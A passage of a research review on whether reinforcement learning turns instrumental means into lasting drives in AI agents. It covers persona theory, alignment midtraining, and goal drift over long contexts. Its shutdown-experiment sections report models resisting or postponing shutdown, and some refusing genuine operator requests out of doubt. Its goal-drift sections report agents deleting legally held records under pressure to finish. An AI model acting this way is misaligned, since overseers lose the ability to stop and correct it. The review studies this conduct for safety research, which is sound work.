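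Real training may also stop well before the optimum, and a strong habit slows progress. GRPO can't reinforce skipping the object when the agent takes it in every attempt in a group. With groups of four, that happens 66% of the time if the agent takes the object in 90% of attempts, and 96% of the time if it does so in 99%. A nearly universal habit can therefore persist through much training even when nothing in the objective favors it.

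This correction doesn't apply directly to a goal that never comes up in training. The reward and the penalty are both averages over the episodes the agent plays, so a missing goal contributes nothing to either. How the agent behaves when it meets that goal depends on what carries over from the goals it trained on. Learning to leave spare servers alone in coding tasks might carry over to organizing a conference, or the old habit might stay at 0.90 there. A maze agent has no earlier habit, so its key-seeking in a new maze must come from training, from its architecture or from chance. A language model's behavior could also come from its pretraining text, which may well be the main source on unfamiliar goals.

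### Selecting old behaviour or creating new

How much of a trained agent's behavior can be explained by habits learned from text depends on how much reinforcement learning adds. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay published by Anthropic, explains that some AI developers think post-training mostly draws out what the model could already do. A pretrained model has seen good and bad code and can write either, and on this view further training just makes it write good code more often.

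Marks and colleagues cite two conflicting results from 2025 on whether later training gives models new abilities. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data, which suggests that later training adds little. Donoway and colleagues found that small pretrained models fine-tuned on difficult chess puzzles appear to learn to solve them from scratch. Marks and colleagues call the matter very poorly understood.

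Both results concern abilities, and a drive needs very little new ability. GPT-OSS-20B could already walk to a key, and a frontier model can already rent a server. What matters here is whether the tendency was there before, and one way to check is to run the starting model many times. If it shows a behaviour with probability p in one attempt, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in k attempts is

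1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model shows a habit in 1% of independent attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1% with one attempt and 92% with 250. A brief test of the starting model could therefore miss a habit that reinforcement learning later makes common.

The penalty formula makes the line between selecting a behaviour and creating one rather blurry. If a behaviour has a starting probability of one in a million and earns 1 more unit of reward than anything else the model might do, the optimum raises its probability to about 2% with β = 0.1 and to 99.8% with β = 0.05. This is technically selection, since the starting model could already produce the behaviour, but nobody would have found it by testing that model.

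A long enough series of selections can produce such a behaviour in stages, even if the starting model would practically never have done it. For example, if the behaviour has two parts, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance, and the first part earns some reward by itself, training can make the first part routine. The whole behaviour then occurs about once in a thousand attempts.

Researchers can break a network's activity down into features, patterns that often correspond to recognizable concepts, and compare them before and after the later training. *The Persona Selection Model* reports that most features carry over, and that Minder and colleagues found under 1% to be specific to the later stage. The new features often relate to refusals, false information, the model's emotions or chat formatting. This counts against the idea that later training rebuilds the model, but a drive might need only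 a new connection between old features. Marks and colleagues also warn that the methods may be better at finding features that carried over than new ones.

Preferences, at least, can appear during later training. The Anthropic team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises it a probability exercise if a coin lands heads, and the task of working out how to poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The model then continued the user's text from the point where the coin lands. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, it favoured whichever outcome led to the task it preferred, while the pretrained model it was built from typically gave each outcome about 50%. Later training had therefore created a preference that affected even text the model wrote as the user. However, Anthropic's training aims to make the model averse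 to harmful tasks, so this result doesn't show a means turning into an end.

### Training on documents about AI

Researchers can also deliberately change the pretraining prior and see how long the change lasts. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only what the models learned about AI. Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, a stage called *midtraining*. For two of the models, the team added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in the documents given to one model and misbehaves in those given to the other.

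The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios with two options each. The misaligned option, the one that goes against what developers want, was meant to be attractive for a wide range of goals, for example because it kept the AI running or gained it resources. In other words, it usually offered a convergent means. The models chose it this often before any further training:

| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Scenarios without |
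|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that stories about AI are partly self-fulfilling. The good stories clearly had a large effect, but the effect of the bad ones is less convincing. Each scenario was tested with its options in both orders, so a model that ignored their content would score 50%. The rise from 45% to 51% therefore looks more like a move towards ignoring the options' content than the growth of a bad habit. The score did not rise on scenarios without matching documents.

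The model had also trained on material close to the test answers, since each scenario in the first group had an average of about 2,800 documents written around the same situation. The 6% in the last column is more impressive because it shows that the effect of the good stories carried over to scenarios nobody had written documents for.

The team then gave all the models the same further training. The models first imitated sample conversations, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers through direct preference optimization (DPO). When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with ordinary pretraining chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, and the one trained on good stories chose it 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad stories also did better than the ordinary one.

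So a habit learned from text can survive further training. But DPO is derived from the penalized objective above and keeps the model near its starting point, which gives old habits an unusually good chance of surviving. Tice and colleagues didn't test reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores a program or a mathematical answer by checking it. Frontier agents get a lot of this training.

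OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a test with that kind of training. Korbak and colleagues took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one version on 230,000 of the good documents, one on 230,000 of the bad ones, and one on neither. They then trained all three to imitate worked examples, and used reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning questions. They left out safety training so that it couldn't mask the effect of the documents.

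On the multiple-choice scenarios from the earlier study, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller and all three did much better than the earlier models. The order did not hold on tests that were less like the documents. Across seven chat tests, the versions with good and bad documents differed noticeably on only two. The version with good documents did better on a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone, and the version with bad documents did better on a benchmark about concern for human well-being. Both matched or beat the version without documents on every chat test.

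The agentic tests checked for secret rule-breaking and for cheating on coding problems that have no honest solution. The three versions didn't differ significantly on average across these tests. The version with good documents did best at not falsifying logs and worst at verifying a long document. OpenAI suggests that either set of documents may simply have made AI misbehaviour more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behaviour from later rewards.

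This is evidence against relying on a few stories to keep an agent from hoarding servers. It is weaker evidence that habits learned from text in general fade with further training, because the 340 million tokens of documents were a small, late addition, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may have been too few. A habit of picking up whatever looks useful could come from the whole of pretraining. The tests also measured blackmail, deception and cheating, which may not respond to training in the same way as seeking a means that has no use.

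### Drives that belong to a character

Marks and colleagues have a more general theory of what pretraining contributes, called the persona selection model. To predict text, a language model must learn to imitate the people and fictional characters who produce it. Later training picks out and refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and the agent's behaviour mostly follows from that character's traits. If training rewards output y in response to input x, the theory predicts that the Assistant will become more like a character who would produce y in that situation.

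This explains some puzzling results. Training a model to slip security holes into code can make it express a wish to harm people, supposedly because someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious in general. The same training doesn't have this effect if the prompts ask for insecure code, since complying with a request is no sign of malice. And when the Anthropic team gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a thought about its secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of an AI's runaway goal. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that its later training rewarded that goal, so the goal seems to have come directly from writing about AI.

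A strict version of the theory treats training as Bayesian updating, with the pretrained model supplying the prior:

P(character | y, x) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

The same reasoning applies to an agent that rents a second server, again with invented numbers. A careful character rents one in 95% of the tasks that need it and 2% of those that don't. For a grasping character, the figures are 100% and 80%. The grasping character starts with a probability of 1%. Each rewarded rental on a task that needs the server multiplies the odds in its favour by 1/0.95. If each such episode counts as separate evidence, the grasping character's probability reaches 63% after 100 episodes.

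This is Turner's conclusion reached by a different argument, but it depends heavily on the assumptions. One rewarded episode in which the agent leaves a useless server alone offsets about 31 of the other episodes, so training favours the careful character once such episodes exceed about 3% of the total. And if the careful character always rents a server that the task needs, the rentals don't favour either character, however many there are.

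The persona view differs most from the idea that reinforcement turns means into ends in the last case. On this view, if any competent worker would take a certain means, taking it reveals nothing about the worker's character, and rewarding it repeatedly should not produce a hoarder. The danger comes from rewarding an agent for taking what a decent character would leave alone. The maze findings would therefore carry over badly, because the maze agents had no character to draw on. Marks and colleagues similarly argue that networks that learned chess and Go from random weights can't have got their goal-directed behaviour from a persona.

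A commenter on *The Persona Selection Model* objected that the theory could also have explained the opposite results. Most people who write insecure code are careless rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed to succeed if a model had stayed good-natured after training on such code. The reply was that the code in question doesn't look careless. In about a sixth of the examples, the model opens a file's permissions to every user unasked. The commenter conceded that it is harder to explain away another result, in which training a model on obsolete bird names made it answer as though it were the 19th century. Still, the commenter asked for surprising predictions made in advance, and that request seems reasonable.

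### Whether the character survives more training

In the same discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo quoted *AI 2027*, a forecasting scenario he co-wrote, which describes how a well-behaved character could acquire drives. In the scenario, the model at first gathers information and resources to be a better assistant. Training gradually removes the reasoning that links them to that purpose, and the model comes to pursue information and resources for their own sake.

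Asked whether these goals would belong to the Assistant or the underlying model, Kokotajlo answered that they would be the Assistant's, but that the distinction breaks down as reinforcement learning makes the model less like a text predictor. If he is right, pretraining only delays the process that the maze experiments led people to worry about. This is a forecast, though, and nobody in the exchange cites a model in which it has happened.

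Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona theory for today's models but argues that it will fail for superintelligent ones. In his view, no real superintelligence appears in the training text, so reinforcement learning will have to build one without an example to imitate, and will add its own biases. In the comments, he describes how this might work. Suppose the quality of a model's reasoning varies between attempts. The circuits that imitate people are more active in the ordinary attempts, because there is plenty of human writing at that level, while the best attempts rely more on something new. Rewarding the best attempts would then weaken the human-like circuits.

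A commenter called Fiora disagreed, arguing that the new circuits would mostly make the model better at mathematics or programming, while the prompt would still supply the goal. She was more worried that rewarding relentless focus might strengthen a character from fiction, the AI that will stop at nothing. Neither offers measurements, but the answer affects how developers could counter a drive. Training on better characters could work on Fiora's account, but on Bostock's it would help less with every round of reinforcement learning.

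*How does reinforcement learning affect models*, a LessWrong post, points to a possible symptom of Bostock's process. Under strong reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become harder for people to read, which would be unexpected if training only chose among human-like characters. But a model's reasoning can change without its goals changing. Marks and colleagues think it unclear whether models treat their reasoning as part of the Assistant's behaviour. They expect much larger amounts of later training to leave more room for goals that belong to no character, though they had not noticed their theory's predictions getting worse during 2025, when such training grew substantially.

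Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that a model will end up with whatever motives produce the behaviour that gets those motives selected. This prediction doesn't depend on the model having a character, since a careful character and a reinforced habit can both produce that behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that models that behave the same way in training can behave radically differently in deployment. *From personas to intentions* says persona research can't yet determine which motive is behind a behaviour, because it mostly catalogues responses to familiar prompts. The post recommends looking inside the models and testing them in situations where competing motives would produce different behaviour.

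A drive toward useless means is one such situation. If an agent hoards servers because of its character, it should also show other grasping behaviour, and training that changes its character should reduce the hoarding even if that training never involves servers. If the hoarding is instead a habit that reinforcement built up over many rentals, it could be much narrower and might persist unchanged when the character changes.

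## Goals stated in words

The keys-and-chests agent could learn that chests were the goal only from its reward. A language-model agent is normally told its goal in a sentence. If drives formed in the mazes because agents couldn't distinguish the goal from whatever usually leads to it, stating the goal in words might prevent such drives.

### Three ways to give an agent its goal

An agent that learns from reward alone has to infer the goal. It can mistake a means for the goal, as in the keys-and-chests mazes, unless training includes enough episodes that separate the two.

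Developers can instead supply a code for the current goal in each episode, as in XLand, where the codes described conditions on objects and players. The agent has to learn from reward what each part of the code refers to and how to achieve it. It is less likely to mistake the goal, because the goal changes between episodes and an agent that always pursued the same thing would do badly. But the agent can still be wrong about whatever stays the same. If a tool helps under nearly every code, the agent can learn to fetch it regardless of the code, at an average loss of only (1 − p)c. A code for standing near a purple sphere also doesn't specify anything else, such as how many other objects the agent may grab on the way.

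A pretrained agent given an instruction in ordinary language knows what most of the words refer to before it receives its first reward. It still has to infer what the speaker left out, such as which limits apply, which of two requests comes first and when the job is done. If the instruction mentions only the means, the agent can mistake the means for the goal. For example, someone who asks for more computing power probably wants it for a particular project, but an overly literal agent might keep acquiring it after the project ends. An instruction can also put so much emphasis on finishing that staying switched on seems to the agent to be part of the job.

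Words have three advantages over codes. A competent reader fills in unstated limits, so a person who asks for a cheap flight needn't add that the agent shouldn't pay with a stolen card. People can also combine words into goals that no designer anticipated, whereas XLand's agents could follow new goals only if they combined conditions that its designers had built in. Finally, a person can say outright that they don't want the agent to use a particular means. A language model can read in one sentence that spare keys are useless, which a maze agent needs many episodes to discover.

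A model may not act on a goal stated in its prompt. For example, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes fetched a useless key even though it was prompted to take as few steps as possible.

### What a stated goal was worth in Boat Race

Çağatan and Zhao stated the goal in only one test. They told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race, and its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. Letting it write much longer answers without stating the goal had made no difference. The reasoning model Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 48.42 without being told the goal.

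Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the unclear task isn't the main reason for the weaker model's low score, since a capable model can infer the goal from the grid. But stating the goal closed 54% of the gap between the two models. They also describe the weaker model's original behaviour as a clear exploit of the reward, which is hard to reconcile with its observed score of −19.94, the lowest of the four models they tested. Stating the goal also raised that score to 6.82. The rest of the gap could come from weaker planning. They give no score for the reasoning model with the goal stated.

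The test involved no training, so no reward favoured behaviour that conflicted with the sentence. In training, the reward comes from a grader, whose criteria may differ from the instruction. In a hypothetical example, a developer tells an agent not to rent spare servers, but the grader checks only whether the finished program passes its tests. If renting a spare server raises the chance of passing from 80% to 85%, disobedience adds 0.05 to the average reward per episode, and training reinforces it.

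The developer could add a penalty for renting, but it works only if the penalty times the chance of catching a rental exceeds 0.05. With a monitor that catches one rental in ten, the penalty has to exceed 0.5, which is half the reward for the whole task. Without such a penalty, the instruction might even do harm, because the agent would practice ignoring a sentence it understands.

### The shutdown experiments

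The best-known dispute about goals stated in words is about whether models try to keep running. According to Thorstad, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve maths problems, and the models ran a command to get each problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would trigger a script that shut the model down. Models that still answered later problems counted as resisting shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

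Thorstad doesn't find this very surprising, since the models had a task and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. Telling the models more clearly to comply with shutdown reduced resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Adding that the model should comply even if this interfered with its task left Grok 4 at 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

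In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated an earlier version of the experiment, run by the AI safety group Palisade Research. They rebuilt the environment from Palisade's transcripts and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each set of conditions. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting the model as compliant only if its next action was to run the command that triggered the shutdown.

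| Conditions | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Maths task only, shutdown partway through | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown comes before all else, and that the model should keep running the command | 100% |
| The same, plus notice that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown request arrives after the task is finished | 100% |

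OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each.

When Gemini didn't comply, it typically wrote about finishing the maths task or saving its progress. Sometimes it took no action, reasoning that this would allow the shutdown, but that also failed the strict standard. In 33% of the failures without a warning and 89% of those with one, Gemini's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One member of the team compared its position to that of an escape-room player who hears a voice announce that taking the key will end the game.

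The Google DeepMind team concluded that unclear priorities explain the behaviour in this environment better than a survival drive. They didn't claim to have ruled out a mild preference for staying on, or that their wording would work elsewhere. The third row of the table changes both the priority of shutdown and the explanation of how to comply, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

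One of the researchers behind the original experiments replied that the teams mostly agree, since Palisade had never claimed to find a survival drive and had itself hypothesized that models resist in order to complete their task. But the researcher disputed that clear wording settles the matter, because telling models that shutdown took priority hadn't eliminated resistance in every model Palisade tested. It is also easy to find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain why the behaviour occurred. It also matters how hard someone had to search for a prompt that produces the behaviour, and Palisade found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt.

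Google DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found they worked less well than the team's own prompts. The team took this as further evidence that models are sensitive to wording. This sensitivity is also a reason not to rely on wording for safety, because a user can't know in advance which version will work.

A critic in the discussion of Google DeepMind's results argued that obedience doesn't show that a model lacks the reasoning people worry about. The model may recognize that staying on would help it reach its goal but give more weight to the instruction. The critic expected reinforcement learning on long tasks to strengthen such reasoning, and doubted that anyone could write a separate instruction against every convergent means of reaching a goal.

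In reply, a member of the team distinguished two tendencies. A model might try to stay on because its current task requires it, or its training might lead it to preserve itself whatever the task. The shutdown experiments fit the first tendency and add little evidence for the second. The critic thought the distinction made little difference to the danger, since a model that works out again in each session that staying on is useful will still resist shutdown.

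The critic may be right about the danger, but the distinction is crucial to whether the maze findings carry over. A model that works out each time that it needs to stay on is using a means correctly, and it should stop trying to stay on once the task no longer requires it, whereas a residual drive would persist. Perfect obedience doesn't rule out a drive, as an example from Thorstad's discussion of shutdown suggests. When asked, his dog drops something disgusting it has picked up on a walk, but it may still prefer to eat it, other things being equal.

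### Obedience that looks like self-preservation

An agent with an unfinished task has to keep running to obey its instruction, so resistance to shutdown at that point could reflect either obedience or a drive. A better test is to ask the agent to shut down when the task is over. Google DeepMind did this in its last condition. Gemini 2.5 Pro had no failures in 1,000 runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its true failure rate in that setting is below about 0.3%. The test would not have detected a drive too weak to override a direct request.

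*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) ran a broader test on seven more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5. It inserted shutdown requests into 150 recorded work sessions, 50 from each of two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 from real conversations between developers and agents. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each session, for 63,000 tests in all. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from the authorized operator. They failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 and 1.4% on the developer conversations.

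In all three sets, the rate was lowest after a message that the team had cancelled the task. In the developer conversations it was 0.3%, compared with 2.7% after a plain order to stop. One would expect this if models resist mostly to finish their work. But the cancellation message didn't mention shutting the model down, so a model with a survival drive would also have had less reason to resist.

Doubt about who sent the request explains some of the other refusals. In a smaller set of runs without signatures, Fable 5's refusal rate on Terminal-Bench 2 was 23.0%, compared with 0.0% with signatures. Such caution can be useful, but a test that measured only refusals would rank Gemini 3.1 Pro as safer than Fable 5, because Gemini rarely refused genuine requests. When Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files and query results, Gemini stopped for 26 of 32 and Fable 5 stopped for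 one.

However, doubt only partly explains the non-compliance. In the developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the signature check had confirmed the request. In one test, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In 12% to 26% of non-compliant responses, depending on the set, the stated reason was that the task took priority, though stated reasons may not be what caused the behaviour. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in the developer conversations, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing.

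If a drive to finish tasks causes much of this behaviour, stronger instructions to finish should increase it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested this with three tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a documented rule. One was to shrink a record store below its size limit, which required deleting records under a legal hold. In half of the runs without a user, they added a line telling the agent to finish the task and sent a reminder each time it tried to stop early, up to six times. Rule-breaking rose from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models. In the one commercial model, it rose from zero to 27.1%.

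The models were the same in both conditions, so a drive acquired in training can't by itself explain the difference. The reminders also gave the agent more chances to break the rule, and Lee and colleagues didn't separate the effect of those extra chances from the effect of the wording. A simulated user who kept asking the agent to justify its actions lowered the rate for the three open-weight models from 68.8% to 41.7%, close to the 38.9% without the added pressure.

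These experiments still allow for one drive created by training, a drive to finish whatever the agent has started. Finishing comes before reward in nearly every training episode, and few episodes seem likely to reward an agent for abandoning a task that the user no longer wants. By the earlier reasoning about p and c, training would then put little pressure on the agent to check whether the user still wants the task done. Such a drive would be goal misgeneralization, but not a means becoming an end, because finishing the task was the goal in training. Kimi's postponement after a verified request fits this explanation, though a single response could have many causes.

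### Keeping to an instruction over a long context

An instruction at the start of a job has to keep guiding the agent many thousands of words later. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, looked for early signs that an agent adopts a means as its permanent goal during one long conversation. The agent managed a simulated stock portfolio with the goal of reducing emissions. As a step towards that goal, it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, when it was supposed to switch back to reducing emissions.

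Among these older models, GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, though it was slightly slow to sell old ones in the hardest condition. To test why drift occurs, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with filler of the same length, which caused much less drift. Replacing the agent's past replies with random strings caused more drift. This suggests that the models were imitating the pattern of their earlier replies, not just losing track of a distant instruction. However, most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

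Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, up to GPT-5.1. They measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (money in stocks that fit the goal − money in stocks that don't) / total budget

An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones scores 0.2. When the goal was profit and messages pressed the agent to care about emissions instead, every newer model's score stayed at practically zero for 30 steps.

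They did worse after taking over from a weaker agent. In one test, GPT-4o mini spent 32 steps reducing emissions as a temporary goal, then ten more in which it should have returned to pursuing profit. Newer models then took over, and only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten steps. Most of the others recognized that profit was now the goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they didn't sell the low-emission stocks they had inherited. An agent that had come to value low emissions for their own sake would have kept buying such stocks, so this looks more like a failure to undo the earlier agent's trades. In a second environment, where agents set the order of patients in an emergency room, most models recovered fully after a takeover.

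Menon and colleagues also found that the prompt's wording mattered. When GPT-5-mini took over from GPT-4o mini in the test with pressure, it followed its goal perfectly only when the prompt explicitly required it to use the whole budget, including stocks already held, for that goal.

A limit on what the agent may do can lose its effect even when the goal doesn't. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, gave agents a task with a safety limit, such as cleaning up an inbox but asking before deleting anything. After some unrelated conversation, the user asked the agent to resume the task and either restated the limit or didn't. The long conversations were only about 6,000 tokens. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the task but broke the limit:

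| Model | Short history, restated | Short history, not restated | Long history, restated | Long history, not restated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 8.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen-3.6 | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 9.5% |

Restating the limit tests for a drive, because an agent strongly driven to do the forbidden thing should still do it after a reminder. GPT-5.5 almost never did. For the small model Qwen3.5-4B, automatically adding the relevant limit back to the prompt reduced violations in the last condition from 31.1% to 4.3%. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly finds that shortening an agent's context is unsafe when it drops the stated limits, but not in itself. The problem extends beyond safety limits. *SEQUOR* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations,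 finds that models follow even a single constraint less accurately as a conversation grows.

A model's trained preferences can also override its instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row under a written rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, the code included comments with arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured speed and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in all ten runs. It showed no comparable drift when the values were reversed.

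Saebo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models hold some values more strongly than others. The comments complicate the comparison, since some were worded as official compliance notices, which a sensible programmer might put ahead of a rule about speed. Without such comments, the agents mostly kept to their rules. Still, the result shows how a drive from training could coexist with a clear instruction. The agent might comply at first and break the rule only later, when its surroundings gave it a reason to, so a short test would miss the drive.

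## Long tasks and the assignment of credit

Short training episodes can leave an agent with a drive that longer ones would have prevented. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization*, using a 14-by-14 gridworld that started with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gained a point for each apple and lost a point when a monster caught it without a shield. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but when a monster ran into an agent carrying one, the monster and the shield both disappeared. Monsters chased the agent and sometimes moved twice in a turn, so it couldn't simply outrun them. The best policy was to go for shields while monsters remained and for apples afterwards.

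Shah and colleagues trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, with ten random starts for each length. They dropped the best and worst agent at each length and ran the other eight through 100 episodes of 200 steps. The curves for the 100-step and 200-step agents are nearly identical. Once the monsters were gone, these agents picked up shields about as often as an agent that moves at random. The 25-step agents shifted somewhat towards apples but kept collecting shields, and finished with more shields and fewer apples than the others.

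Every agent could see the whole grid and the number of shields it held, so it could see when there were no monsters. The 25-step agents also trained at least as much as the others. Each agent trained for at least 3 billion steps, which is 120 million episodes of 25 steps or 15 million episodes of 200 steps.

The 25-step agents lacked experience of a world without monsters. Monsters were almost always present in the first 25 steps, so an agent that always preferred shields scored nearly as well as one that preferred them only when they were useful. In the earlier model, p was close to 1 and the gain from checking, (1 − p)c, was close to zero. Longer episodes continued after the agent had destroyed the monsters. If that took 40 steps, to use an invented figure, shields would be useless for 60% of a 100-step episode and 80% of a 200-step one, and every trip to a shield in that time would leave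 less time for collecting apples. Shah and colleagues credit the improvement to more diverse training, not to length itself. Starting some of the 25-step episodes without monsters should have worked too.

They saw something similar in Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters, without any reinforcement learning. The prompt held ten examples in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Given "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was. The prompt said that the computer gives the answer when it knows all the values, but none of the examples showed a case where it had no need to ask.

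### Where training episodes end

Long tasks may not remove drives in language-model agents as they did in the gridworld, because of when the episodes end. In the training described in *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an attempt ends when the agent declares the task complete or runs out of turns (a turn is one reply by the model, usually with a tool call). Many long tasks have stages, so an agent may find that a password it needed in the first stage is useless in the second. But if a rented server is still running after the whole job is done, the agent never encounters that situation in training, however long the job was. The grader could still check for leftover servers and lower the score.

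*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on credit assignment, puts the usual length of an agent's training attempt at 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens. In one software-engineering setup, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes training on software tasks with a limit of 100 turns. An agent that trains under such a limit and then works on a much longer job is much like a 25-step agent in a 200-step episode.

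### The same credit for every step

On a long task, the reward usually arrives once, at the end, and training has to spread it over everything the agent did. GRPO, the algorithm that compares several attempts at one task, gives every step of an attempt the same credit:

credit = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of eight attempts succeed and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every step of a successful attempt gets +1 and every step of a failed one gets −1. If three of the successes and one of the failures include a request for extra computing quota, the requests receive a net credit of 3 − 1 = +2.

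This could easily be luck. If the agent had scattered four requests at random over the eight attempts, three or more would have landed in successful attempts 24% of the time, and one or fewer would have done so just as often. The credits in a group add up to zero, so an action that has no effect on the outcome gets an average push of zero. Over 1,000 groups like this one, the total push on such an action would be roughly zero, with a standard deviation of about 48. But if half the attempts include a request, and requesting quota raises the chance of success from 45% to 55%, the total push toward requesting would be about 400. Over a long training run, the push toward a useful action therefore becomes much larger than the push from chance associations.

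An action can also accompany success without causing it. For example, attempts with a careful plan might succeed more often and nearly always include a quota request, even though the quota doesn't help. A simple count of pluses and minuses would favour the requests, but the actual update also weighs each step by how unlikely it was, given the text before it. If the agent requests quota after nine careful plans in ten, each of those nine requests gets a push of 0.1. The one attempt without a request gets a push of 0.9 in the opposite direction, which cancels the other nine combined.

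So shared credit doesn't, on average, create a drive towards something useless, but it is slow to remove one. In groups of eight like these, an effect of 10 percentage points on the success rate reaches two standard errors after about 57 groups, whereas an effect of 1 point takes about 5,700. The benefit of a means will therefore show up in training long before the small waste from using it on the wrong tasks. A single step among a hundred often has only a small effect on the outcome, so the problem tends to grow with the length of the task.

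Easy tasks provide even less correction. If every attempt in a group gets the same reward, all the credits are zero. When the reward depends only on success, this happens with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G, where G is the number of attempts and s is the success rate. In the training run described in *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), the agent made five attempts at each task it had always solved before. If its true success rate on such a task is 95%, it learns nothing from 77% of the groups, about waste or anything else.

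Length can also distort the comparison between attempts. *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a 14-turn success and a 50-turn failure at the same task. Software that treats every turn as a separate data point would calculate an average outcome of 14/64, or 0.22, instead of 0.5.

### How small rewards become large ones

Dividing by the standard deviation matters a great deal once the reward includes anything besides success. Suppose all eight attempts succeed, but four waste something and score 0.99 instead of 1. The standard deviation is 0.005, so the wasteful attempts get −1 and the others +1, as they would if the wasteful attempts had failed. The same 0.01 penalty made almost no difference in the earlier model.

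Some training includes such a cost. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection* describes a reward for successful attempts of

1 − 0.1 × max(0, log(N/8192))

where N is the number of tokens the agent wrote. With natural logarithms, an attempt of 16,384 tokens loses 0.07. Groups in which every attempt succeeds can then still teach the agent to be brief.

The same division also magnifies small rewards for a means to an end. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave agents a bonus for correctly predicting what they would observe next, an ability that should be useful for most tasks. The agents, built on models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, did household chores in a text world called ALFWorld. Success earned a reward of 10, while the bonuses totaled at most 0.1 per episode. But when every attempt in a group failed, the bonus was one of the few sources of difference in reward between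 attempts, and the division scaled that difference up to the size of a normal training signal.

All eleven runs that kept both the bonus and the usual division by the standard deviation collapsed. The agents in ALFWorld ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. Cutting the bonus to a tenth of its size didn't prevent this, because the division cancels out the change in size. When Wang removed only the division, the agents did about as well as agents that had never received a bonus.

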